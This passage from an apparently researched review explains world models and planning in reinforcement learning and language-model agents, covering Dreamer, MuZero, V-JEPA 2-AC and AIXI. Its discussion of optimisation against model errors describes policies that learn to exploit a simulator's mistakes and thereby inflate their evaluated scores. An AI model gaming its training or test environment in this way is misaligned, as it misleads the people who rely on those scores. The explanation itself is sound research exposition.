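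In the second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train a new network on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. An action is seven numbers: the change in the gripper's position (three), its orientation (three) and how far it is open (one). Given the representation of the current frame and an action, the network predicts the representation of the next frame. Its training loss is

*average one-step error + two-step error*

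where each error is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual representations. For the two-step error, the network has to use its own first prediction as the input for its second, as it does when it plans.

A person gives V-JEPA 2-AC a picture of the goal, such as the cup in its new place, instead of a reward. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to search for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the picture's representation. It carries out the first action, then plans again.

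The researchers tested the system in two labs that did not appear in its training data, with 10 trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
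| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar room, but they relied on a lot of human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave the planner three pictures in order: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The system switched pictures after a fixed number of steps. In a timed comparison, the planner planned only one action ahead, so the pictures supplied most of the long-range plan. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

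The same comparison included Cosmos, a video generation model that predicts whole images. On one graphics card, Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action and succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. A pick-and-place attempt has 18 steps, so choosing the actions takes over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. Even in 4 minutes, Cosmos could try only a tenth as many action sequences in each round of the search, so the test does not separate the quality of the two models from their speed.

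### DreamerV3: practising in imagination

Replanning repeats a computationally intensive search at every step. An agent can instead use its model in advance to train a policy that then chooses actions almost instantly. Dyna is based on this idea, and DreamerV3 applies it with neural networks. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes three networks that learn at the same time: a world model, a critic that estimates value and an actor that chooses actions.

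The world model compresses each image into a set of discrete codes. It also keeps a running memory of earlier codes and actions, from which it predicts the next codes before the next image arrives. Its loss is

*prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss*

- The prediction loss is the error in reconstructing the image from the codes and the memory, plus the error in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues.
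- The dynamics loss is the gap between the codes the model predicted and the codes it computed once it had the image. Reducing this loss improves the predictions.
- The representation loss measures the same gap, but reducing it changes the codes to make them easier to predict.

Codes that contain no information would minimize the last two losses, because they are perfectly predictable. The reconstruction error counteracts this, and DreamerV3 also stops reducing the gap once it is below about 1.44 bits.

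To train the actor, DreamerV3 starts from a situation in its stored experience and runs the actor and the world model together for 16 imagined steps. It adds up the predicted rewards and uses the critic's estimate for the rewards after the last step. Training makes the actor's choices more likely if this total is higher than the critic's prediction, and less likely if it is lower. A small bonus for varied behaviour keeps the actor exploring. In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples each action from the actor without looking ahead.

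DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, reports that on a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks it did better after 100 million frames than two strong rivals did after a billion.

Its best-known result is in Minecraft, where an agent must gather materials and make a series of tools before it can mine a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. The reward comes only from finding 12 items in order, so an agent that acts at random earns almost nothing. Every DreamerV3 agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, and none of the methods they compared it with did. Training took 9 days on one graphics processor. VPT, an earlier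 OpenAI agent, needed recordings of human play and 720 processors for 9 days. The researchers made the game somewhat easier for DreamerV3 by letting it break blocks without holding down a key for a long time and by providing ready-made crafting actions.

### Dreamer 4: learning without playing

DreamerV3 learned by acting in Minecraft and observing the results. A partly trained robot that learns this way can break things. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap therefore trained Dreamer 4 only on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it act in the real game during training (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025).

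Training has three phases. In the first, a large transformer learns to predict video. The researchers mix the representation of each frame with random noise, and the network learns to recover the clean version from the noisy frame, the earlier frames and the player's actions. The main loss is

*(0.9τ + 0.1) × squared error*

where τ is the share of the mixture that is clean, from 0 for pure noise to 1. The weighting puts most of the effort into frames with something to learn from. To generate a new frame, the model starts with pure noise and cleans it up step by step. A typical model of this type needs 64 or more steps. Dreamer 4 also learns to match the result of two small steps with one large step, so that it needs only four. It can then simulate the game in real time on one graphics processor.

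In the second phase, the model learns to predict the human players' actions and rewards for a given task, which gives the agent a policy that imitates people. In the third phase, the agent practises with this policy inside the frozen model. Training makes an action more likely if its imagined return is at least as high as expected and less likely otherwise, and it penalises the policy for moving too far from the imitation policy.

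In testing, the agent played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. An agent built by fine-tuning Gemma 3, Google's vision-language model, to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Practice in imagination also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, most of all for the hardest items.

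The diamond results of the two Dreamer agents are easy to misread side by side:

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of recorded human play |
| Images | 64 × 64 pixels, plus an inventory list | 640 × 360 pixels |
| Controls | Include ready-made crafting actions | Mouse and keyboard only |
| Diamonds | Every training run found at least one | Found in 0.7% of test episodes |

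A training run includes thousands of episodes, so finding one diamond during a run is much easier than finding one in a given hour. Dreamer 4's task was also much harder, though it was easier in one respect. The researchers gave the agent a fixed list of intermediate tasks that leads up to the diamond, so people supplied the outline of the plan, as they did with V-JEPA 2-AC's pictures.

The experiments on the world model may matter more than the diamond result. A human player attempted 16 tasks inside the simulated game, such as building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the larger version of Oasis, the best earlier model in the test. However, Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

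The model also needed very few recordings that included the player's actions. With action data for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement it got with action data for all of them, on two measures of image similarity. This is promising for robots, because the internet has a huge amount of video, but almost none of it includes a record of muscle movements or motor commands.

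### MuZero: searching with a model that predicts no observations

Reconstructing 640 × 360 images is a lot of work if the agent only has to choose the best action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, whose model doesn't predict images. MuZero turns an observation, such as a board position or a game screen, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. From a hidden state and an action, the model computes the next hidden state. It also predicts the reward, the value and the policy.

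For training, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play, computes the hidden state at the start and runs its model forward with the recorded actions. As Google DeepMind (2020) explains, the predicted reward should match the observed reward, the predicted value should match the sum of the observed rewards that followed, and the predicted policy should match the result of the search that MuZero ran at that point in the game. The loss adds up all three errors:

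*Σ over steps (reward error + value error + policy error)*

Nothing in this loss requires the hidden state to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

Like MC-AIXI-CTW, MuZero chooses actions with Monte Carlo tree search, but it ends each simulation with its predicted value instead of finishing with random moves. Its predicted policy steers the search towards promising actions, an idea that Veness and colleagues had tried on a small scale in the cheese maze. The agent then picks an action with a probability proportional to how often the search visited it. If 50 simulations tried three actions 30, 15 and 5 times, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

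The policy network is then trained to predict those same proportions. Search usually finds better moves than the network first suggests, so this training improves the network's suggestions and gives the next search a better starting point. MuZero can also search old games again with its improved model. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze did this 90% of the time in Atari tests, so it needed less new data.

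In 2019, MuZero achieved the best results up to then on Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that it also reached superhuman performance in Go, chess and shogi, even though it had to learn how those games work, while AlphaZero had used the actual rules. MuZero's Atari scores varied between training runs. The supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, the version published in *Nature*, gives results for 10 runs on each of five Atari games. The average score on Ms. Pac-Man was about 210,000, with a standard deviation of 16,000. On Q*bert it was about 237,000, with a standard deviation of 193,000, so a single run on that game would be weak evidence of MuZero's average score.

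### Value equivalence

MuZero's success suggests that a model can be useless for predicting observations and still be excellent for choosing actions. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, makes this idea precise. Take a policy π and a function *v* that gives each state a value. The Bellman update of a state *s* is

*expected value of [r + γ v(s′)]*

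where *r* is the reward for following π from *s*, and *s′* is the next state. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if it gives the same Bellman updates for all of them.

Suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. Opening it earns nothing, both rooms are worth 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The correct value update for opening the door is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A model that assigns probability 1 to the red room also gives 9, so it works perfectly for deciding whether to open the door, even though its log-loss is infinite the first time the blue room appears.

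The reason to build models this way is to save a network's limited capacity for details that affect decisions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that classical methods fit a model without considering how the agent will use it, so they may model irrelevant aspects of the environment. Grimm argues that the principle explains why MuZero and several related agents work.

A value-equivalent model can give wrong updates when the goal changes, because it was only right about the values it was built for. If the blue room's value drops to 0, the correct update for the door is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but the model still gives 9. Adding more functions to the set makes the requirement stricter. For example, the model can give the correct update for a function that is 1 in the red room and 0 elsewhere only if it has the right probability for the red room. If the set contains every possible function,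 the model has to get all the probabilities right, and value equivalence becomes ordinary accuracy. By contrast, PETS and V-JEPA 2-AC learn how their machines move without reference to any reward, so they can take on a new goal in the same environment without retraining.

There is also experimental evidence that irrelevant detail is worth learning. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues tested versions of DreamerV3 whose representations learned from only some of the usual signals. Performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct the image, and less on learning to predict rewards and values. DreamerV3 also outperformed MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation, but the two agents differ in too many ways to attribute this to image reconstruction.

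This is probably because rewards provide little information. In Minecraft, an agent might play for minutes without a reward, and during that time a model that learns only from rewards and values has little to learn from. A model that also predicts frames has thousands of pixels to learn from in each one. So value equivalence seems right about what a finished model needs for a fixed goal, but it is less helpful as a guide to training one.

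### Compounding errors

A rollout is a simulated sequence of steps in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. The earlier 50-step forecast, with its 60% chance of being entirely right, would cover only two and a half seconds of Minecraft. Finding a diamond takes a person about 24,000 steps. To have the same 60% chance of predicting all of them correctly, the model would need to be 99.998% accurate at each step.

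This calculation is too pessimistic about errors that are harmless, as many are. For example, a cloud in the wrong place has no effect on mining. But the calculation also treats errors as independent, which they rarely are. After a mistake, the model's next input may be a situation that never occurs in reality, so the model has no training data for it. An error that grows by 10% at each step is 117 times as large after 50 steps. In the Minecraft test, Oasis would go wrong in this way after the player had placed a few blocks, and it began to fill in large structures that the player had never built.

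Better training reduces the problem. V-JEPA 2-AC's two-step loss partly trains the network to predict from its own imperfect predictions. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the earlier frames when it generates a new one, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in them. It also predicts the clean frame directly, whereas many similar models predict the difference between the clean frame and the noise. Hafner and colleagues tested this choice on 20-second generated videos, using a score for which lower is better. The full model scored 57, and a version that predicted the difference scored 124.

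Another remedy is to keep rollouts short, as DreamerV3 does with its 16 steps. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the first 16 steps of a constant stream of rewards make up less than 5% of its total value, so the critic has to estimate the rest. If that estimate is wrong, even a perfect rollout won't help much. The advantage is that the critic estimates long-range value directly, instead of building it up from hundreds of predictions that each depend on the last.

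Replanning helps for a similar reason. Each new rollout starts from a real observation, so it doesn't inherit the previous rollout's errors. In one test of V-JEPA 2-AC, the planner's top-ranked movement was in the right direction but only about half as long as it should have been. An error like that would ruin a long plan carried out without feedback, but a planner that gets a new observation after every movement can make up the difference with the next one.

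It also helps if an agent can tell when its predictions have become unreliable. In PETS, the 20 simulated copies drift apart as the rollout gets longer. Once they have spread out enough, the average reward is about the same whatever the agent does, so distant and unpredictable events have little influence on its choice. When Chua and colleagues varied the rollout length on the half-cheetah, the planner did badly with very short rollouts because it ignored later consequences. With long rollouts, the model that predicted a single outcome did badly, but the ensemble still did well.

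### When planning selects the model's mistakes

Compounding error would be a problem even if the agent chose its plans at random. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted return adds a second problem, because a plan can score highly either because it is good or because the model overestimates its return.

Suppose 100 plans are all worth exactly 5, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The planner will choose the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 7.5, or about 8.2 if there are 1,000 plans. Every plan is still worth 5, so the larger search has only found a larger error. Real plans do differ in value, so searching is still worthwhile, but the chosen plan will tend to be worse than it looks. Training a policy in imagination has the same weakness. If the model wrongly predicts that walking into a certain wall produces a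 diamond, the policy will learn to walk into that wall.

An agent that acts in the real environment can correct this error. When it walks into the wall and gets no diamond, it adds that experience to its training data. This is partly why PETS and DreamerV3 keep collecting data as they learn. Dreamer 4 can't collect data this way, so it needs some other protection against such errors.

One remedy is to use an ensemble of networks. If five networks make independent errors, averaging their estimates cuts the standard deviation by a factor of √5, and the best of the 100 plans appears to be worth 6.1 instead of 7.5. The errors are never fully independent, though. If none of the training data shows the machine falling over, all five networks may be wrong about falls in the same way. Chua and colleagues also found that, in unfamiliar situations, the variance each network predicts sometimes collapsed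 to zero or grew towards infinity, which could disrupt planning. They had to keep the variance within the range found in the training data.

Pessimism goes further than averaging. Suppose five networks predict these returns for two plans:

| | Predicted returns | Average | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9, 8, 10, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Plan B | 20, 4, 18, 5, 6 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

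PETS uses the average and would choose plan B. A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty for disagreement and would choose plan A. Plan B is a reasonable gamble if the agent can learn from the result, since trying it will show which networks are right. If the agent can't learn from the result, or if a bad result would destroy the robot, plan A is better. But an agent that is too pessimistic will never do anything that its data doesn't already cover well.

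A simpler form of caution is to keep the agent close to behaviour in the model's training data. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of V-JEPA 2-AC's arm to about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were rare in that data. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from the imitation policy has the same purpose. Its designers also trained the policy on clips in which players succeeded at a task, but trained the video predictions on an ordinary sample of play, because a model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

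These precautions seem to have worked, because practising in the model made Dreamer 4's policy better at the real game. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the model's mistakes, it would have got worse. The experiment tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

### Video models that train and test robots

In 2026, much of the work on world models concerns robots. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training these models further by trial and error on real machines is slow and can be dangerous, so researchers use video models in place of the real world. *WoVR+* (2026) uses a world model as the simulator for this training, much as Dreamer 4 does. *Physical Canvas* (2026) adds touch to vision, which should help with tasks such as gripping, where the camera often can't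 see the point of contact.

Other systems merge the world model and the policy, including two described in *WAM-RL* (2026). Cosmos Policy turns a pretrained video model into a robot policy with one further stage of training, and can plan by generating future observations along with its actions. DreamZero also predicts future states and actions together, and it handles unfamiliar tasks and different robot bodies substantially better than conventional vision-language-action models. *WAM-RL* uses reinforcement learning to improve both the policy and the world model while the robot is operating, whereas most earlier work improved only the policy. This gives the world model a chance to correct its mistakes, as DreamerV3's could.

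Researchers also use video models to test policies that they trained elsewhere. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) includes a 2025 project that evaluated Google's Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator built on Veo, the company's video generator. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that video models should be judged by the decisions they support rather than by how realistic their videos are, which is the usual standard.

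That standard is easier to meet for some purposes than for others. Suppose two policies succeed 90% and 80% of the time in the simulator, but 60% and 50% of the time on a real robot. The simulator overestimates both success rates by 30 percentage points, but the better policy still scores higher. This ranking is much less reliable if one of the policies was trained in the simulator, because that policy may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. Its score would then be inflated more than the other policy's, and only a test on the real robot, or at least in a different simulator, could reveal this.

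## How language-model agents are trained to predict and then to earn reward

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query, a program or a command for a computer to run. Developers train one large network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it write text that earns more reward. Most of these agents have no separate search procedure like the one in PETS.

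### Predicting recorded text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The loss in the first stage, pretraining, is the log-loss added up over the text:

*loss = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens)*

Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce this loss.

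*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole process for a family of open models. The largest model learned from 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data were synthetic, so "recorded text" now includes much that no person wrote. The developers then trained the model with the same loss on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, which included records of agents at work.

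In those records, both the agent's commands and the computer's replies are tokens, so the network learns to predict both. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of prediction. Predicting the next command provides a policy, because an agent can run the predicted command. Predicting the reply to a command provides a world model. One network can do both, but a low log-loss on commands doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of the replies.

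The replies also cover only commands that somebody tried. If every administrator in the data backs up a database before deleting it, the log-loss never penalises a wrong prediction about deleting it without a backup. Suwandi's bound on the extra log-loss grows in proportion to how much more often the agent reaches a situation than it appears in the training data. If the agent reaches it 100 times as often, the bound is 100 times as large. There is no bound for an action that nobody tried.

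### Mistaking its own choices for evidence

A predictor can also go wrong with actions that are common in its data, because the people in the data often knew something that the record leaves out. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give the example of two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor trained on records of the expert correctly learns that a prize follows whichever box the expert opens. If the predictor then chooses a box itself at random, it still predicts a prize with probability 1, although the real probability is one half.

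They call this self-delusion, and their second example shows how it can persist despite evidence. One of five levers pays 75% of the time, and each of the others pays 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best lever pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The agent imitates the expert without knowing which lever is best, so it initially pulls each lever with probability 0.2.

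Suppose the agent happens to pull lever 3. If the expert had done this, it would be good evidence for lever 3, and Bayes' rule would raise its probability to

*0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6*

But the agent chose without any knowledge, so the probability should stay at 0.2. The table shows the two calculations as lever 3 keeps failing.

| | Probability that lever 3 is best, if the agent's choice counts as evidence | Correct probability |
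|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing lever 3, before the result | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After one miss | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| After two misses | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| After three misses | 0.67 | 0.01 |

Each pull of lever 3 multiplies its odds against any other lever by 6, and each miss divides them by only 3, so the odds double every time the lever fails. In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulations, the deluded agent pulled lever 3 on 19 of 20 turns, although lever 1 was the best and the agent collected only 5 rewards in the whole run. With the correct calculation, the agent was pulling lever 1 nearly every time by the end of all three runs.

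The correction removes one term from Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the result. The two calculations are

*P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)*

*P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)*

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The notation do(*a*) marks an action that the agent chose itself, which is evidence only through its result. AIXI already works this way, because its programs take actions as input and don't predict them. The problem arises for language models because pretraining treats every token as something to predict.

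*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to false statements by language models. Suppose a model has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who write that Maxwell is the author usually have a reason, so a model trained to predict what people write becomes more likely to repeat the claim once its own guess is in the text. This is one plausible cause of such errors among several. Ortega and colleagues expect little self-delusion when the context reveals the hidden fact, as it would if the model had the paper's title page.

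### Learning from reward

Pure imitation is also limited because it does not reward an agent for doing better than the people it imitates. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from a Google DeepMind team, cites Gato, an agent that learned more than 600 tasks by imitation. Gato consistently did worse than specialised systems and could not exceed expert level.

Reinforcement learning allows the agent to try things and learn from the results. The reward can come from human judgements. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

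*probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))*

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, there is a 73% chance that people prefer it. The language model then trains on the scores of its own answers. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language models, OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT to follow instructions, and ChatGPT brought the approach to the general public in 2022.

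For many tasks, a program can check the result instead, by running tests on code or comparing an answer with the known solution. The *K2-Horizon* developers trained separate copies of their largest model for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The developers merged the copies by combining their weights, then trained the result to imitate demonstrations in the areas where it was still weak. So reinforcement learning is not always the last stage. Training after the prediction stages took 13.3 days, with 4.7 for reinforcement learning and 8.6 for imitation.

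Most of these methods use a policy gradient. In its simplest form, the update after an attempt is

*new θ = θ + α × A × ∇ log π(y | s)*

Here θ stands for the network's weights rather than a hidden fact, and α is again a learning rate. π(y | s) is the probability that the agent writes the text *y* after reading *s*, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The advantage *A* measures how much better the attempt turned out than expected. The update makes the text more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, as when training DreamerV3's actor.

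One way to estimate the advantage is to attempt the same task several times and compare the rewards. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) uses this method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), to train a small model that controls simulated robots by writing code. In each round, the model attempts 16 tasks 8 times each. Suppose 2 of the 8 attempts at a task succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the other 6 earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. GRPO normally also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all 8 attempts succeed, or all 8 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

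PPO, one of the model-free methods that PETS outperformed on sample efficiency, estimates the expected reward with a critic instead. It also limits how far one update can go. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the limits so that raising a token's probability above 1.28 times its old value, or lowering it below 0.8 times, does not improve the training objective.

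A single reward at the end of a long task doesn't show which steps the agent got right and which it missed. Gao and colleagues describe an agent that has to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. It finds the plate but puts it away without washing it at the sink. The final reward is 0, even though finding the plate was right.

The policy-gradient update is model-free because it doesn't require predicting what an action will do. The computer's replies are context for the agent's next command, but the update only changes the probabilities of the text the agent wrote. Like the model-free commuter at the locked coffee shop, the agent learns from actions it has taken, whereas AIXI works out the value of an action before trying it.

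"Model-free" describes only the learning rule, not everything the network can do. Pretraining has taught the network a lot about the consequences of actions, and reinforcement learning may strengthen its use of that knowledge if doing so earns reward. We can't tell from the update rule whether the trained agent plans or pursues reward as a goal.

### How an agent's own experience corrects it

Training an agent on its own actions reduces self-delusion because no hidden knowledge guides those actions. If an agent opens one of the two boxes at random 1,000 times, it finds the prize about 500 times. A predictor trained on those records learns the correct probability, one half.

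Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches, ten of which always had the same correct setting while the other five changed from game to game. A small network first learned from experts who knew the full code, so it learned to predict success after moves that were guesses. The researchers then trained it on its own games, which were labelled as failures when the code was wrong. The gap between its predicted chance of success and the true chance, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

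The extra training corrected the network's predictions but barely raised its success rate at finding the code, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The expert records were still useful, because a network trained only on random play succeeded just 0.05% of the time.

An agent can also misjudge a plan because it imitates people who would carry it out badly. In a card game from the same paper, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, regardless of the later choices, and every other sequence loses.

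Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Such a player starts with a diamond and wins with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and starts with a heart and wins with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An agent that imitates only the winners therefore starts with a diamond just a third of the time. A diamond is the best opening, but the agent chooses it less often because random players usually fail to win after it.

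The agent itself would not waste an opening diamond, since every winner who started with one went on to play two more. Each time the agent trains on its own winning games, its odds of starting with a diamond double, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in finite games with known states, repeating this process leads to an optimal policy if the original players sometimes tried every action and the network fits each new set of games perfectly.

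Reinforcement learning on language models is a less tidy version of the same process. An agent that guesses an author's name wrong loses reward if a checker finds the mistake, so it may learn to look the name up. But a policy gradient changes what the agent does without directly training its predictions of the results. This learning also depends on the reward detecting the error, and a human judge may prefer a confident wrong answer. *Algorithmic Compression* describes learning from human feedback as an empirical attempt to correct the mismatch, and treats finding a principled method that works at scale as an open problem.

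Ortega and colleagues propose a more direct remedy in which an expert is present during training. The agent acts, and the expert, who can see the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The agent is trained with log-loss on the expert's choice, while its own action determines what happens next. Old recordings can't replace the expert, because they stop being useful as soon as the agent acts differently from the person recorded.

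### Where prediction and search come in

Developers can add prediction and search to an agent that learned without them, most simply by letting it write out its reasoning before it acts. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* credits OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, with showing that longer, trained reasoning could improve results in mathematics and coding.

This reasoning sometimes contains explicit predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that had to configure a mail server. Before running anything, the model correctly predicted that changing the server's routing table alone would fail, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it consults that table. It changed the list of recipients instead. The model had got this order wrong before the researchers used reinforcement learning to improve its predictions of how environments respond. Across a set of computer tasks, this training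 raised the accuracy of the predictions in its reasoning from 69.9% to 78.3%.

An agent can also propose several actions and choose among them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes systems that use a language model to simulate each proposal. In WMA, an agent for using websites, the simulator predicts in words how each action would change the page, and a value function scores the descriptions. These systems work much like the lever agent, which compares expected rewards, but they usually look only one or a few steps ahead.

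Gao and colleagues measured how much such a simulator helps. Their agent, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, played 274 text games about household chores. At each step it proposed four actions, and the researchers compared ways of choosing one. For the methods in the last three rows of the table, a critic estimated the chance of success after each action.

| How the agent chose its action | Games won |
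|---|---|
| Took a single proposal | 54.4% |
| Took the most common of four proposals | 56.9% |
| Simulated each proposal with an untrained language model | 61.7% |
| Simulated each proposal with a language model trained on the game | 66.4% |
| Tried each proposal in a copy of the real game | 70.4% |

The trained simulator beat the majority vote by 9.5 points, with a standard error of 2.5, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. Its predictions were exact 99.7% of the time when the result followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when an action revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed cabinet. The predictions were still accurate enough for choosing actions. When the researchers gave the critic the real results instead, the agent won 65.3% of games, no more than with the simulated results. They left the list of available actions outdated in this test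 to match the simulator, which could not update it.

The same researchers then used the simulator only during training. The agent acted as usual but also received a training signal that favoured the proposal with the best predicted result. Because the simulator and critic could be wrong, the method gave this signal more weight when similar comparisons had matched real outcomes. Gao and colleagues trained the simulator by log-loss on the results of the agent's own actions, which pretraining on other people's records doesn't cover. The agent succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% for ordinary PPO with a similar amount of real play. On a harder set of science tasks, the success rates were 52.9% and 39.3%.

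These gains are large, but the simulator may not account for all of them. The best refinements of PPO matched the new method on the household games and trailed it by 6.5 points on the science tasks. That 6.5-point margin is a better estimate of what the new method adds.

Results with larger models are mixed. *CivWorldBench* (2026) gave an agent forecasts and advice from other language models in a civilization-building strategy game. Compared with letting the agent review its own plan, advice from Sol raised its score by 1.40 points and advice from Opus raised it by 1.28, but advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66.

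Even a perfect simulator may not help if the agent has to decide when to use it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let agents test actions in an exact copy of their environment before committing to them. Most models, though not the GPT-5 family, did worse on average with this option than without it. Some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases across the whole study, which also included questions about images. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In Gao and colleagues' test, a fixed procedure simulated every proposal and took the best one, so the agent didn't have to judge when to simulate or how to interpret the results.

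### What stays fixed and what adapts

Developers normally freeze the weights after training. The agent's behaviour can still change during a task because its output depends on everything in its context window, the text it can process at once. The context window includes the agent's instructions, the results of its actions and its earlier reasoning.

*Algorithmic Compression* explains why prediction training produces this ability. Suppose a network trains on sequences of flips from many coins, each with a different bias. No single probability of heads fits every coin, so the network has to learn to estimate each coin's bias from its earlier flips. After 70 heads and 30 tails from a new coin, it should give heads a probability of about 0.7, with no change to its weights. This is amortised inference, in which one pass through the network roughly matches the result of a full Bayesian calculation.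 Researchers dispute how close this brings language models to Solomonoff induction.

An agent that learned by a model-free rule can still respond to new information immediately. It retains that information only while it is in the context window, unless it saves a note and reads it again later. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained with context windows of up to 512,000 tokens, while AIXI conditions on its entire history.

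A simulator can adapt in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a language model with frozen weights as a simulator to predict the results of AI experiments. The system runs a few of the most promising experiments and adds the real results to the simulator's context, which improves its predictions for the next proposed experiments.

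## Three views on whether current systems approximate AIXI

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW to approximate AIXI. The developers of language models had no such aim, but some researchers now describe these models as the best approximation of AIXI found so far. Others think language models resemble AIXI only as predictors, or that AIXI solves a different problem. Part of the disagreement is about the word "approximate", which has at least three meanings here.

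### What "approximate" can mean

*On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) introduces AIXI as a proposed answer to how to solve artificial intelligence with infinite computation. An algorithm approximates AIXI in the limit if its choices become as good as AIXI's when it has unlimited computing time. The ε-optimal agent that Leike proved limit computable meets this standard. Genewein and colleagues write that such algorithms are guaranteed to improve with more computation, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. An algorithm can therefore approximate AIXI in the limit and still be useless on any computer anyone could build.

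MC-AIXI-CTW does not meet this standard. More computing time brings its choices closer to the best plan under its own suffix trees, but those trees still cover only a fixed number of recent bits. It approximates AIXI in structure, because both predict with a weighted mixture of hypotheses and choose actions by search. Other systems might share only part of this structure, such as a predictor like AIXI's without a similar planner.

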